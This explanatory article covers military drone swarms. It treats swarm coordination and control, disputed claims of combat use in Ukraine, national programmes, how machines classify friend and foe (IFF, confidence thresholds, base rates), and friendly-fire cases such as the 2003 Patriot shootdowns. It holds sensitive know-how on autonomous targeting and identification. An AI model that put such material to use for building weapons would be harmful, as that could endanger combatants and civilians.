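# Military Robot Swarms That Classify Friend and Enemy: Coordination, Control of Territory and Risks

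## What a military robot swarm is, and what exists in 2026

A military robot swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that coordinate through local sensing or messages and adjust their joint behaviour without a command for each unit. Engineers took the idea from bees, ants and starlings, whose groups find food or turn in the air without a leader. Most of the machines today are small drones. Armed forces want them to work in groups because a group can carry on after losses and can present more targets than a defender has shots. They also want to stop using one trained pilot for every drone.

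A swarm that fights repeats a cycle of five steps: sense, label, share, allocate and act. Cameras, radars and radio receivers on each machine collect data. Software then labels each object it finds by estimating what it is and which side it belongs to. It may label an object hostile, which means that the system has classified it as an enemy or a threat. That label is a technical judgment and does not by itself make an attack lawful. The machine shares the label by radio, and the group combines it with reports from other machines that may have seen the same object from another angle. The group then allocates tasks so that, for example, one drone keeps watch while another attacks, and two do not chase the same truck. Finally, the machines act and begin sensing again.

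The order matters for safety because each step treats the previous step's output as correct. If one drone labels a bus as a troop carrier, the others receive a report of a troop carrier, and the allocation step assigns a drone to pursue it.

### Swarms and other groups of machines

Manufacturers, officials and journalists use the word "swarm" for several arrangements that differ in how each machine gets its task and in what happens when events don't go as planned.

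| Arrangement | How each machine gets its task | When something unexpected happens |
|---|---|---|
| Mass launch | Planners load a route and a target before take-off | Each machine flies on by itself |
| Light show | One script fixes every position and time | The script runs on or stops |
| Leader with followers | Followers keep station on a lead machine or copy it | The group depends on the leader's survival |
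| One operator, many machines | A person sets tasks through software, which works out the routes | The operator or the central software replans, while the link holds |
| Swarm | The machines settle tasks through messages or by sensing their neighbours | The machines reassign the work among themselves |

Launching many drones at once does not make them coordinated. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, published in July 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, points to evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones have been less efficient than smaller ones because they lacked good planning software. Robert Tollast, the RUSI land-warfare researcher who wrote it, also notes that the Chinese drone light shows that lead people to imagine a swarm attack on Taiwan are entirely pre-programmed.

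Many machines under one operator are the hardest case to distinguish from a swarm, because "single operator, multiple platforms" refers to the number of people in control, while "swarm" refers to what the machines communicate to each other. One operator could direct a hundred drones that never exchange a message, or a hundred that settle every detail among themselves, and many products fall in between. Tollast observes that it is not technically hard to give one operator's salvo some automatic reactions, such as changing route or turning back when it meets electronic jamming. Drones that each react separately, however, have not made a joint decision.

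Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, define a swarm as a group of drones that has no central controller or designated leader and adapts as a whole at machine speed. They illustrate this with an imagined battle between two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, a single operator commands scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy and avoids collisions by itself, so ten of them could choose the same target. The Red drones compare what they see, assign one drone to each target, and keep their shared picture current over short-range links even after jamming has cut them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick count only Red as a swarm. Experts interviewed in 2025 by The Cipher Brief, a US national-security outlet, gave a looser definition, requiring only at least three drones that act autonomously and coordinate as flocks or insects do.

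### Radio links, control and the human role

The units in a swarm need a network to share information. In an ordinary radio network, every unit communicates through one hub, so losing the hub cuts off all of them. In a mesh network, the units relay messages for one another, so a report from a drone behind a hill can reach the rest through two or three others. If one relay crashes, the message takes another path, if one exists. Relaying also extends range. Tollast notes that links carrying high-definition video can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, which makes rebroadcasting from other drones or ground vehicles critical.

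A mesh network carries messages between devices but does not make decisions for them. Bates and Quick found that even specialists confuse these two functions. All 25 US Army officers and civilian modernisation staff they interviewed blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of a reliable common picture at the front. Bates and Quick argue that more bandwidth would only help each device reach a distant cloud server and would not help the devices agree with one another.

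The source of that agreement depends on the kind of control. Under central control, one computer, on the ground or aboard a lead machine, receives all the reports and sends out the tasks. Having all the information in one place lets it find a good overall plan, and according to Bates and Quick this design is easier to scale up. But the group loses its direction when the computer fails or the link to it breaks. Under distributed control, each machine holds its own copy of the shared picture and the machines decide together. Missing messages cause the copies to differ, so the machines have to keep synchronising them. Engineers of large data centres know this problem well, but it is much harder to solve between moving aircraft with unreliable radios.

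Some distributed groups need far less than a common picture. Hungarian researchers reported designing a 100-drone swarm with no central controller, using algorithms modelled on animal flocks, according to The Cipher Brief. In a flock, each member responds mainly to its near neighbours and doesn't need a map of the whole. This is enough for drones to move together without colliding, but probably not for dividing 40 targets among 60 drones, a task for which Bates and Quick's demand for a common picture is more convincing.

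With a human "in" the loop, a machine waits for a person's approval before it attacks. With a human "on" the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. Both phrases come from thinking about one weapon and one decision, so they fit a swarm awkwardly. A person might approve each strike, a list of targets, or only an area within which the machines choose, and a manufacturer could describe any of these as human control. One person can also follow only a limited number of machines.

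### Where the idea came from

Modern military theory first treated swarming as a way for people to fight. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), by John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the US research institute RAND, divided the history of war into four forms (melee, massing, manoeuvre and swarming) and described swarming as a coordinated way of striking from all directions in repeated pulses. Their swarmers were small, dispersed units of soldiers with very good communications. In the same year, Sean Edwards's *Swarming on the Battlefield* examined ten historical cases, from the horse archers of the Asian steppe to the Somali militias who fought US troops in Mogadishu in 1993. Edwards explained the attackers' success or failure mainly by how hard they were to catch, whether they could hit from a distance, and how much better they knew the situation than their opponents did. Paul Scharre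 applied the idea to machines in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), written for the Center for a New American Security in Washington. He argued that large numbers of cheap, networked robots could restore the mass that advanced armies had given up for a few expensive platforms. He also distinguished four ways to coordinate a swarm: central control, a hierarchy of leaders, consensus, and coordination that emerges as each machine reacts to the others.

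The hardware followed slowly. In 2006 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran experiments they called swarms. According to RUSI, these took weeks to plan, and a computer on the ground fed data to a handful of drones that had little processing power aboard. By 2015 the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station. That year the chip maker Nvidia released the TX1, a small processor that Tollast credits with moving the computation onto the drones. The best-known trial came in October 2016, when US Navy F/A-18 jets released 103 Perdix drones, small fixed-wing aircraft, over a test range in California. The Pentagon reported that they made decisions collectively and adapted their formation in flight. The demonstration showed that such a group could fly, but the drones were unarmed and over friendly ground, so it did not show how they would fare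 against jamming and gunfire.

### The dispute over whether swarms exist

Sources disagree about whether drone swarms are already used in combat. In August 2025, after interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick wrote that they had "seen no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". The next month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer to coordinate groups of drones in attacks on Russian positions. The Decoder, a technology news site that relayed the report, added that analysts regarded this as the first consistent use of swarm technology in combat. In July 2026, however, Tollast wrote that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields, and that "single operator, multiple platforms" was the best description of current technology. On 30 September 2026, Fink and Westlake wrote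 in *NATO Drones*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), that Ukraine already used drone swarm systems and that Swarmer's software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), also following the *Journal*, describes missions in which one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route, while others attack and determine when to release their munitions. The attackers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* adds that the bomb-carrying drones decide among themselves which of them will strike. Most missions used three drones, some units had sent up to eight, and tests had reached 25. The crew was three people (a planner,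 a navigator and an operator) instead of the nine needed conventionally. If that crew flew the typical three drones, the software cut staffing by two-thirds but still left one person per drone.

The bombers' choice of who strikes and when is swarm behaviour under the definition at the start of this section, because the machines settle it by exchanging messages and nobody commands each one. But it is a very small part of swarm behaviour, a single decision between two or so aircraft on their way to a position that a human had marked. Three drones are just enough to meet the looser test that The Cipher Brief reported. Bates and Quick would ask whether the group could carry on after losing its scout, which the accounts of the typical mission don't show. According to Firstpost, Tollast said in 2025 that Ukraine's operations were not yet a full swarm in the strictest sense, but that even limited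 autonomous coordination was an important milestone.

The figure of 100,000 missions is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is Swarmer's own count and "supported" could mean either that a group of drones divided its targets or that a single drone held its course under jamming. One Ukrainian officer told the *Journal* that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, which is a far smaller but firmer count of coordinated attacks. Swarmer's description of its product is also closer to Tollast's view than to the word "swarm". In an October 2026 release on its purchase of designs from the drone maker Vataga, Swarmer calls the product software that lets one operator control hundreds of platforms. Fink and Westlake likewise explain "coordinated autonomy" as one operator supervising several systems that navigate, exchange information and divide tasks. Swarmer and Tollast therefore describe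 much the same thing, and much of their disagreement is about what to call it.

The accounts differ in substance on the human's role, though. In the version The Decoder relayed, an operator marks the area for attack, and the drones then decide when and how to attack "without ongoing human intervention". In Fink and Westlake's version, the software selects the drone best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chances of survival, and the operator then confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. Both could be true of different missions, since a moving vehicle needs fresh confirmation in a way that a known trench line does not. But when the operator approves only an area, no person reviews a hostile label before the drones act on it.

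Several of the people making these claims have a commercial interest in them. Bates is founder and chief executive of Cachai, a start-up that licenses distributed-systems software for national security, and her article advises the Pentagon to require that kind of software in its tenders. Quick founded a firm that provides services in the same field. Both stand to benefit if true swarming does not exist yet but is achievable soon. Fink stands to benefit if it already exists. Swarmer (2026) names him as President and US chief executive in its third-quarter results, and the CEPA article contains the words "we develop these systems". The company is listed on Nasdaq and reported quarterly revenue of $25,554 against operating expenses of about $9.4 million, so its combat record is a large part of what it can show investors. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to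 give more weight to descriptions of what the drones did than to the labels either side uses.

Better definitions would not show how well such a group copes when the situation changes. Samuel Bendett, who advises the US research organisation CNA, told The Cipher Brief that the components existed but that "none of it has really come together yet". He argued that a moving force, unlike an airfield, requires the group to notice changes and replan. Mike Studeman, a retired US rear admiral, thought true swarms in complex operations were "probably a bridge too far today". Those interviews date from 2025, and the field moves quickly, but at the end of November 2026 Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, was still saying that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser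 Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

Commentators often cite Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, in discussions of swarms. It used 117 partially autonomous drones with autopilot and machine-vision software. Tollast calls it "swarm-like", but The Cipher Brief reported that it relied heavily on human direction, which would make it a very successful coordinated raid rather than a swarm.

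### Programmes in Europe, China and the United States

Outside the United States, many of the known systems are still plans. "Fielded" here means that forces use the system in operations, "demonstrated" means that someone has shown it in a test, and "announced" means that it exists as a plan, a contract or a display.

| Country | System or programme | Status | What it did or promises | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
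| Ukraine | Swarmer software, three to eight drones | Fielded | Drones choose which of them strikes, and when | SAN |
| Ukraine | Swarmer software, 25 drones | Demonstrated | Tests only | SAN |
| United Kingdom | Defence Investment Plan | Announced | "Operational impact through AI-enabled swarms" | RUSI |
| United Kingdom | Mixed Multi-Domain Swarms | Announced | Contracts from the defence ministry's laboratory | The Cipher Brief |
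| Sweden | Saab drone programme | Announced | Soldiers to control 100 drones at once | The Cipher Brief |
| Germany | Quantum Systems' AI-controlled drones | Demonstrated | Tests with the German military | The Cipher Brief |
| China | Flight through a bamboo forest, 2022 | Demonstrated | A group of drones steered between the stalks | The Cipher Brief |
| China | Jiu Tian carrier aircraft | Announced | Reported to carry up to 100 smaller drones over 4,000 miles | The Cipher Brief |

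The Swedish programme, despite its name, is described as one operator controlling many machines. China's forest flight was a feat of navigation, but the obstacles were stationary and the drones were not under fire. Jiu Tian, an 11-ton uncrewed aircraft that China unveiled at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, would carry drones to a distant place, but this does not show whether they could coordinate once there. Bendett imagines China sending 10,000 drones at a US carrier group in the first days of a war over Taiwan. That scenario relies on China's factories, which make some 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and the drones would not need to coordinate. Bates and Quick say that research on distributed control of physical machines is advancing especially in China, which is a more relevant sign of progress on coordination.

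The United States has fielded many drones but has had trouble making them work together. The Biden administration launched the Replicator programme in 2023 to deliver thousands of autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025, but the programme fell short of that goal. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), again relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the software frequently failed in field exercises to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles, and that a Pentagon analysis judged many of the systems vulnerable to jamming of GPS and communications. These failures affect the label, share and allocate steps, which distinguish a swarm from a collection of drones. Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril held one of Replicator's contracts for swarm software, said the programme could have gone better but added, "big picture, I don't think it was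 that bad".

Luckey's company, L3Harris and Swarm Aero share contracts for prototype software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of uncrewed machines. The Cipher Brief reported the contracts but gave no results, so their status is "announced". Swarm Forge, one of several projects in a Pentagon memo of January 2026, has the same status. Breaking Defense quoted the memo as seeking "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". In July 2026 the Pentagon gathered nearly all its drone work under one office. The founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, lists "swarming software" in the portfolio, but the office has fielded only hardware. ExecutiveGov (2026) counted more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels delivered during 2026 to Central Command, which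 runs US operations in the Middle East, but these deliveries are not evidence that the machines coordinate.

The largest American plan is to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Led by a four-star officer, it would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. The US has 11 such combatant commands and last created one, Space Command, in 2019 (*Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Reuters report in The Straits Times). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the schedule: talks with Congress on the command's powers by 31 December 2026, a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027, and initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but according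 to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act.

Congress may well not back the Pentagon's planned autonomous command, AUTOWARCOM. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up money was to come from a budget reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in the annual defence policy bill also looked shaky. The command has been announced but not yet set up. Even if it opened on schedule, it would start as a headquarters that buys and integrates machines, and the software to coordinate them would still be unproven.

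## How one machine tells friend from enemy

A swarm's response to a target begins with one machine's judgment about one object. Calling the object hostile combines answers to three separate questions: what it is, whose it is, and whether anyone may attack it. Cameras and radar can often show that an object is a truck or a jet, but they are much worse at showing who owns it. Identifying the owner usually takes a coded radio signal or good knowledge of where friendly units are. Permission to attack depends on law, orders and what the object is doing at that moment, so correctly identifying its type and owner isn't enough. Attacking an enemy ambulance, for example, is normally unlawful.

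A military can also correctly recognize an object as a drone but be wrong about whose it is. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near the Mexican border that seemed threatening. According to lawmakers cited by Funk and Toropin (2026), the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, part of the same government.

### Coded questions and replies

Identification friend or foe (IFF) tries to establish ownership without recognising the object at all. One craft carries an interrogator, which asks a coded question, and the other carries a transponder, which answers it. An exchange takes a fraction of a second:

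1. An operator or a computer selects an object, and the interrogator transmits a coded question towards it on a frequency of 1,030 megahertz.
2. The transponder on the other craft checks that the question is valid. In encrypted modes it can do so only if its crew has loaded the same secret key as the questioner.
3. If the question is valid, the transponder automatically sends a coded reply on 1,090 megahertz.
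4. The interrogator waits for a short, fixed time and compares any reply with the one it expects. The delay also gives the distance, which helps to match the reply to the right object.
5. A correct reply marks the object as a friend. If the time runs out, the system records only that no valid answer came.

In the 2003 Iraq war, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Pentagon designed Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 and securely encrypt both questions and replies. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, an assessment by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), also describes a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that can draw an answer from a transponder in standby. This query is useful because pilots sometimes silence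 their transponders to keep enemy receivers from detecting the replies, as Breaking Defense (2020) reported.

A valid reply is good evidence of a friend, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of an enemy. An airliner can't give a valid reply because its civil transponder has no military key. A friendly aircraft may also fail to give one because its transponder is broken, missing or loaded with the wrong code, or because the interrogator is faulty. A rule quoted by Breaking Defense allows for this by requiring a shooter to have both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile", meaning separate evidence that the object is an enemy.

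Some of that evidence can come from non-cooperative identification, which uses an object's radar echo, heat or radio emissions and needs no help from the object. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress after the 1991 Gulf War, covers this separately from question-and-answer systems. It also has a chapter on land targets, with a section on soldiers on foot, who rarely carry anything that could answer a radio query.

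Small drones have mostly lacked transponders too. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua relayed a claim that up to 50 per cent of downed drones had been lost to friendly fire before Ukraine introduced an identification system called UA DroneID. The claim comes from a presentation of that product, so it is weak evidence for the size of the problem. Cossack Labs, one of the developers, says the product is mainly meant to reduce losses to friendly air defence and electronic warfare. In Russia, United24 Media reported, the state arms group Rostec was testing an identifier weighing under 90 grams on a surveying drone. If nearly every friendly drone carried a working device of this kind, a missing signal would be better evidence that a drone was an enemy's, but it would still not help to classify a soldier or a civilian van.

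### The categories between friend and hostile

Because the evidence is so often incomplete, armed forces don't sort objects into only two groups. NATO's standard identities have seven categories:

| Identity | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pending | The system has detected the object, but nobody has evaluated it yet |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it, and the evidence does not settle its identity |
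| Assumed friend | It is probably friendly, but confirmation is missing |
| Friend | The evidence shows that it belongs to friendly forces |
| Neutral | It supports neither side |
| Suspect | Its features, behaviour or origin suggest that it may be hostile |
| Hostile | Its features, behaviour or origin indicate that it is a threat |

An object is "neutral" if the observer has identified it as neither friend nor enemy, and "unknown" if the observer has not been able to identify it. A fishing boat is neutral once the crew has recognised it as a fishing boat, but unknown when it is only a faint radar echo at night. Software that can only choose between "friend" and "enemy" will put neutral and unknown objects in whichever group they resemble more. Even if an object is hostile, a force may fire on it only when the rules of engagement, the orders that tell the force when it may use its weapons,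 allow it.

### Recognising a target from sensor data

Target recognition usually starts by working out what an object is. A camera produces a grid of pixels, and a radar produces a pattern of echoes. The software first detects regions that stand out from the background. It then classifies each region by comparing it with patterns learned from labelled examples, and gives each category it knows a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score for "tank" exceeds a threshold that the designers or users set, the software reports a tank.

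Lowering the threshold lets the software detect more real tanks, but it also mistakes more tractors for tanks. Raising it has the opposite effect, and neither change makes the software better at telling objects apart.

The confidence score can be read as a probability only after testers have confirmed that about 90 per cent of the objects scoring 0.9 are what the software reported. Even then, it applies only in conditions like those of the test. In many classifiers the scores across all the known categories must add up to 1, so an unfamiliar object can still get a high score. If engineers trained the software only on tanks, trucks and buses, the scores for a combine harvester are split among those three, and "tank" may get 0.9.

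Collecting examples to train recognition software is slow. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) reports that the software needs thousands of images before it can reliably tell friendly from enemy forces. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards who had been adding pictures of battlefield objects called it "a mammoth task". British, American and Australian troops shared training data for such software in a 2026 experiment on drone swarms.

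Distance reduces accuracy because it removes detail. When the distance doubles, an object's height and width in the image both halve, which leaves a quarter of the pixels. In 1958 the US Army researcher John Johnson measured how much detail human observers needed in an image. Converted to pixels, his results mean that an observer needs about 2 pixels across a target's smaller dimension to detect it half the time, 8 to recognise it as a tank, and 13 to tell which model of tank it is. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view, a tank 2.4 metres high spans 2 pixels at about 4.3 kilometres, 8 at just over one kilometre, and 13 at about 660 metres. So for most of a drone's approach, its camera shows that something is there but not what it is. Software doesn't follow Johnson's numbers exactly, but it works from the same limited detail.

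Camouflage has a similar effect at close range because it breaks up a vehicle's edges and its contrast with the surroundings. A tank that has lost its turret no longer has the outline that the software learned, while a burnt-out wreck may keep that outline even though it is no longer a threat. Snow, smoke, a new anti-drone cage or an unusual camera angle can also produce pictures unlike the training images. The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Got Targeting System Updates In Flight In Recent AUKUS Demo* describes recognition systems as only as good as their databases, and likely to have trouble when an unknown threat appears or a known one looks unusual. In that earlier trial by the same three countries, engineers retrained the models while the drones were flying. This corrects a known gap faster, but someone first has to notice the mistake and supply the right label.

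Armed forces publish few measurements of how often such software is right, and neither account of the allied trials gives an error rate. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported a comparison between soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps and Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis software. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Recognition software has had more than two years to improve since then, so those percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The drop in snow is more useful, because it shows how much a single accuracy figure can mislead when the weather changes.

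### When both sides look the same

Even a machine that identified every vehicle and drone model correctly could not always tell which side was using it. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and infantry carriers, have put captured vehicles back into service, and fly the same Chinese-made commercial quadcopters. Correctly identifying a vehicle as a BMP-1, a Soviet infantry carrier, therefore does not show which side is using it. Painted markings help until mud covers them or the enemy copies them. Location also helps, but only while the front line is clear and friendly units' reports of their own positions are up to date.

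Trials can make this problem look easier than it is. The earlier allied trial included British Challenger 2 tanks and Warriors, along with Czechoslovak-built relatives of the BMP-1. A classifier could tell those apart by shape alone, but shape would not help it tell one army's BMP-1s from another's.

Intent is harder still to identify, because software can only infer it from behaviour, and the same behaviour can have many causes. A car speeding towards a checkpoint may carry a bomb or a woman in labour. A soldier who surrenders keeps the same uniform and may still be standing beside the same vehicle, so the label "enemy soldier" remains correct after an attack has become unlawful. The evidence of surrender may be a dropped rifle or raised hands, perhaps a few pixels across and visible for a few seconds. In Ukraine, some soldiers have surrendered to camera drones, but human pilots were watching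 the video and understood the gesture.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

The share of flagged objects that are really hostile depends on how common hostile objects are. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. Its software flags 90 per cent of the hostile ones, which makes 90. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 900, which makes another 90. Of the 180 flagged objects, only half are hostile. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

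P(hostile, given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 90 per cent accurate. With the same error rates in other places, the meaning of a flag changes completely:

| Share of objects that are hostile | Chance that a flagged object is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 4,001 | 0.2% |

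The last row comes close to a real campaign. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot air-defence system's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, and put the ratio at 4,000 friends to each enemy. Patriot made far fewer false alarms than the imaginary classifier, but with so many friendly aircraft, even rare errors were likely to produce an accident. The same ratio makes a missing IFF reply weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If only 1 per cent of friendly transponders fail, 40 friendly aircraft will not reply for every enemy present.

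How sure a machine or a commander should be before attacking depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, Cw the cost of a wrong attack, and Cm the cost of missing an enemy. An attack does wrongful harm only if the object is not hostile, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw. Holding fire does harm only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

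(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm

Adding p × Cw to both sides and dividing by Cw + Cm gives

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If attacking a friend and missing an enemy are equally bad, the threshold for attacking is a 50 per cent chance that the object is hostile. If attacking a friend is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent, and a flagged object with a 50 per cent chance of being hostile is well below it. To reach 99 per cent where one object in ten is hostile, the software would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1 per cent of friends, down from 10 per cent, while still catching 90 per cent of enemies. With 4,000 friends for every enemy, it could wrongly flag only about one friend in 440,000.

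Fear for one's own life lowers the threshold. A crew that thinks a missile is heading for it may treat a missed threat as nine times worse than a mistaken shot, which brings the threshold down to 10 per cent. The formula doesn't determine whether that ratio is right, because weighing the two errors is a moral and military judgment. It also leaves out a third option, which is to wait for more sightings, either from the same machine or from several combined. The law imposes a separate duty in cases of doubt, which a commander can't remove by weighing the errors differently.

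### The Patriot cases of 2003

Patriot is a crewed, ground-based US system of radars and interceptor missiles. Its main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. In the same campaign, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

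A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003. The battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight at the battery's crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

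The British Board of Inquiry traced the wrong label to both the software and the Tornado. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles from around the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The software also used the missing IFF reply as evidence, but the Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply. The cockpit may not have displayed this fault. The ground crew had checked the system before the engines started and found it working. The aircrew had procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew it was broken.

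The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which might have let the crew identify the aircraft if its IFF fault had left that mode working. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The Board thought this picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also found that a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

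The Board found that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence. A separate US Central Command report, quoted by FlightGlobal, also referred to "perceived self-defence". The rules thus allowed a crew to fire on a target that had been mislabelled. The operators' training made them less likely to question the label, because they had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats more than on false alarms. According to a US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

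In the other fatal case, a Patriot unit classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and shot it down. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked a US fighter, and the pilot bombed the radar, Fox News reported. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side believed it was an enemy missile system.

The Defense Science Board was cautious about exact causes because the data were often incomplete. But it criticised Mode 4 IFF for performing "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed. Its remedies included safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over a largely automatic system. In the Tornado case a human crew decided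 to fire, which suggests that operators would also need better information and more time.

### Friendly fire since 2024

Crews made some of the same mistakes two decades later with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking ships in the area that night, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook a returning jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

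The mistake began with a missing friendly label. Air Force Times (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reported that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had dropped out for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had a history of intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays. The watch team did not know that it wasn't working, so they could easily mistake an equipment failure for evidence about the jets. After the firing began, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

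The Navy's explanations differ in emphasis. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention faulty equipment. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships generally. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting the ships' combat system. The investigators still held the captain responsible because they judged his decision wrong given the information he had. Training and equipment both mattered, since working IFF would have produced fewer bad labels and a well-drilled team might have caught this one.

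In the largest recent friendly-fire case, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and reports that all six aircrew survived. The next day Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Rogoway could not confirm the sources' account. The cause is still uncertain, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the losses as friendly fire without giving one. If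 the *Journal*'s sources are right, a crewed fighter mistakenly shot down three large jets of a type that Iran does not fly.

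## How many machines combine their judgments about a target

A major reason to have several machines watch the same object is that one machine can correct another's wrong label. Identity fusion combines their reports into one estimate of the object's identity. The calculation is short, but it works only if each report adds new evidence, which is hard to ensure when machines relay one another's messages.

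### From separate reports to one estimate

Fusion begins with deciding which reports refer to the same object. Software keeps a track for each object, a running record of its position and movement, and compares every new report with the existing tracks. Suppose two drones each locate a truck with a typical error of 10 metres. The two reported positions will typically differ by about 14 metres (the square root of 10² + 10²), so reports 12 metres apart may well describe one truck, but they may also describe two parked side by side. Movement makes matching harder. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in two seconds, so the software has to estimate how far the truck has moved since an old report before comparing that report with a new one. Matching errors carry into later stages, so if the software merges reports about a tank and the ambulance behind it, it can give the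 ambulance the tank's label.

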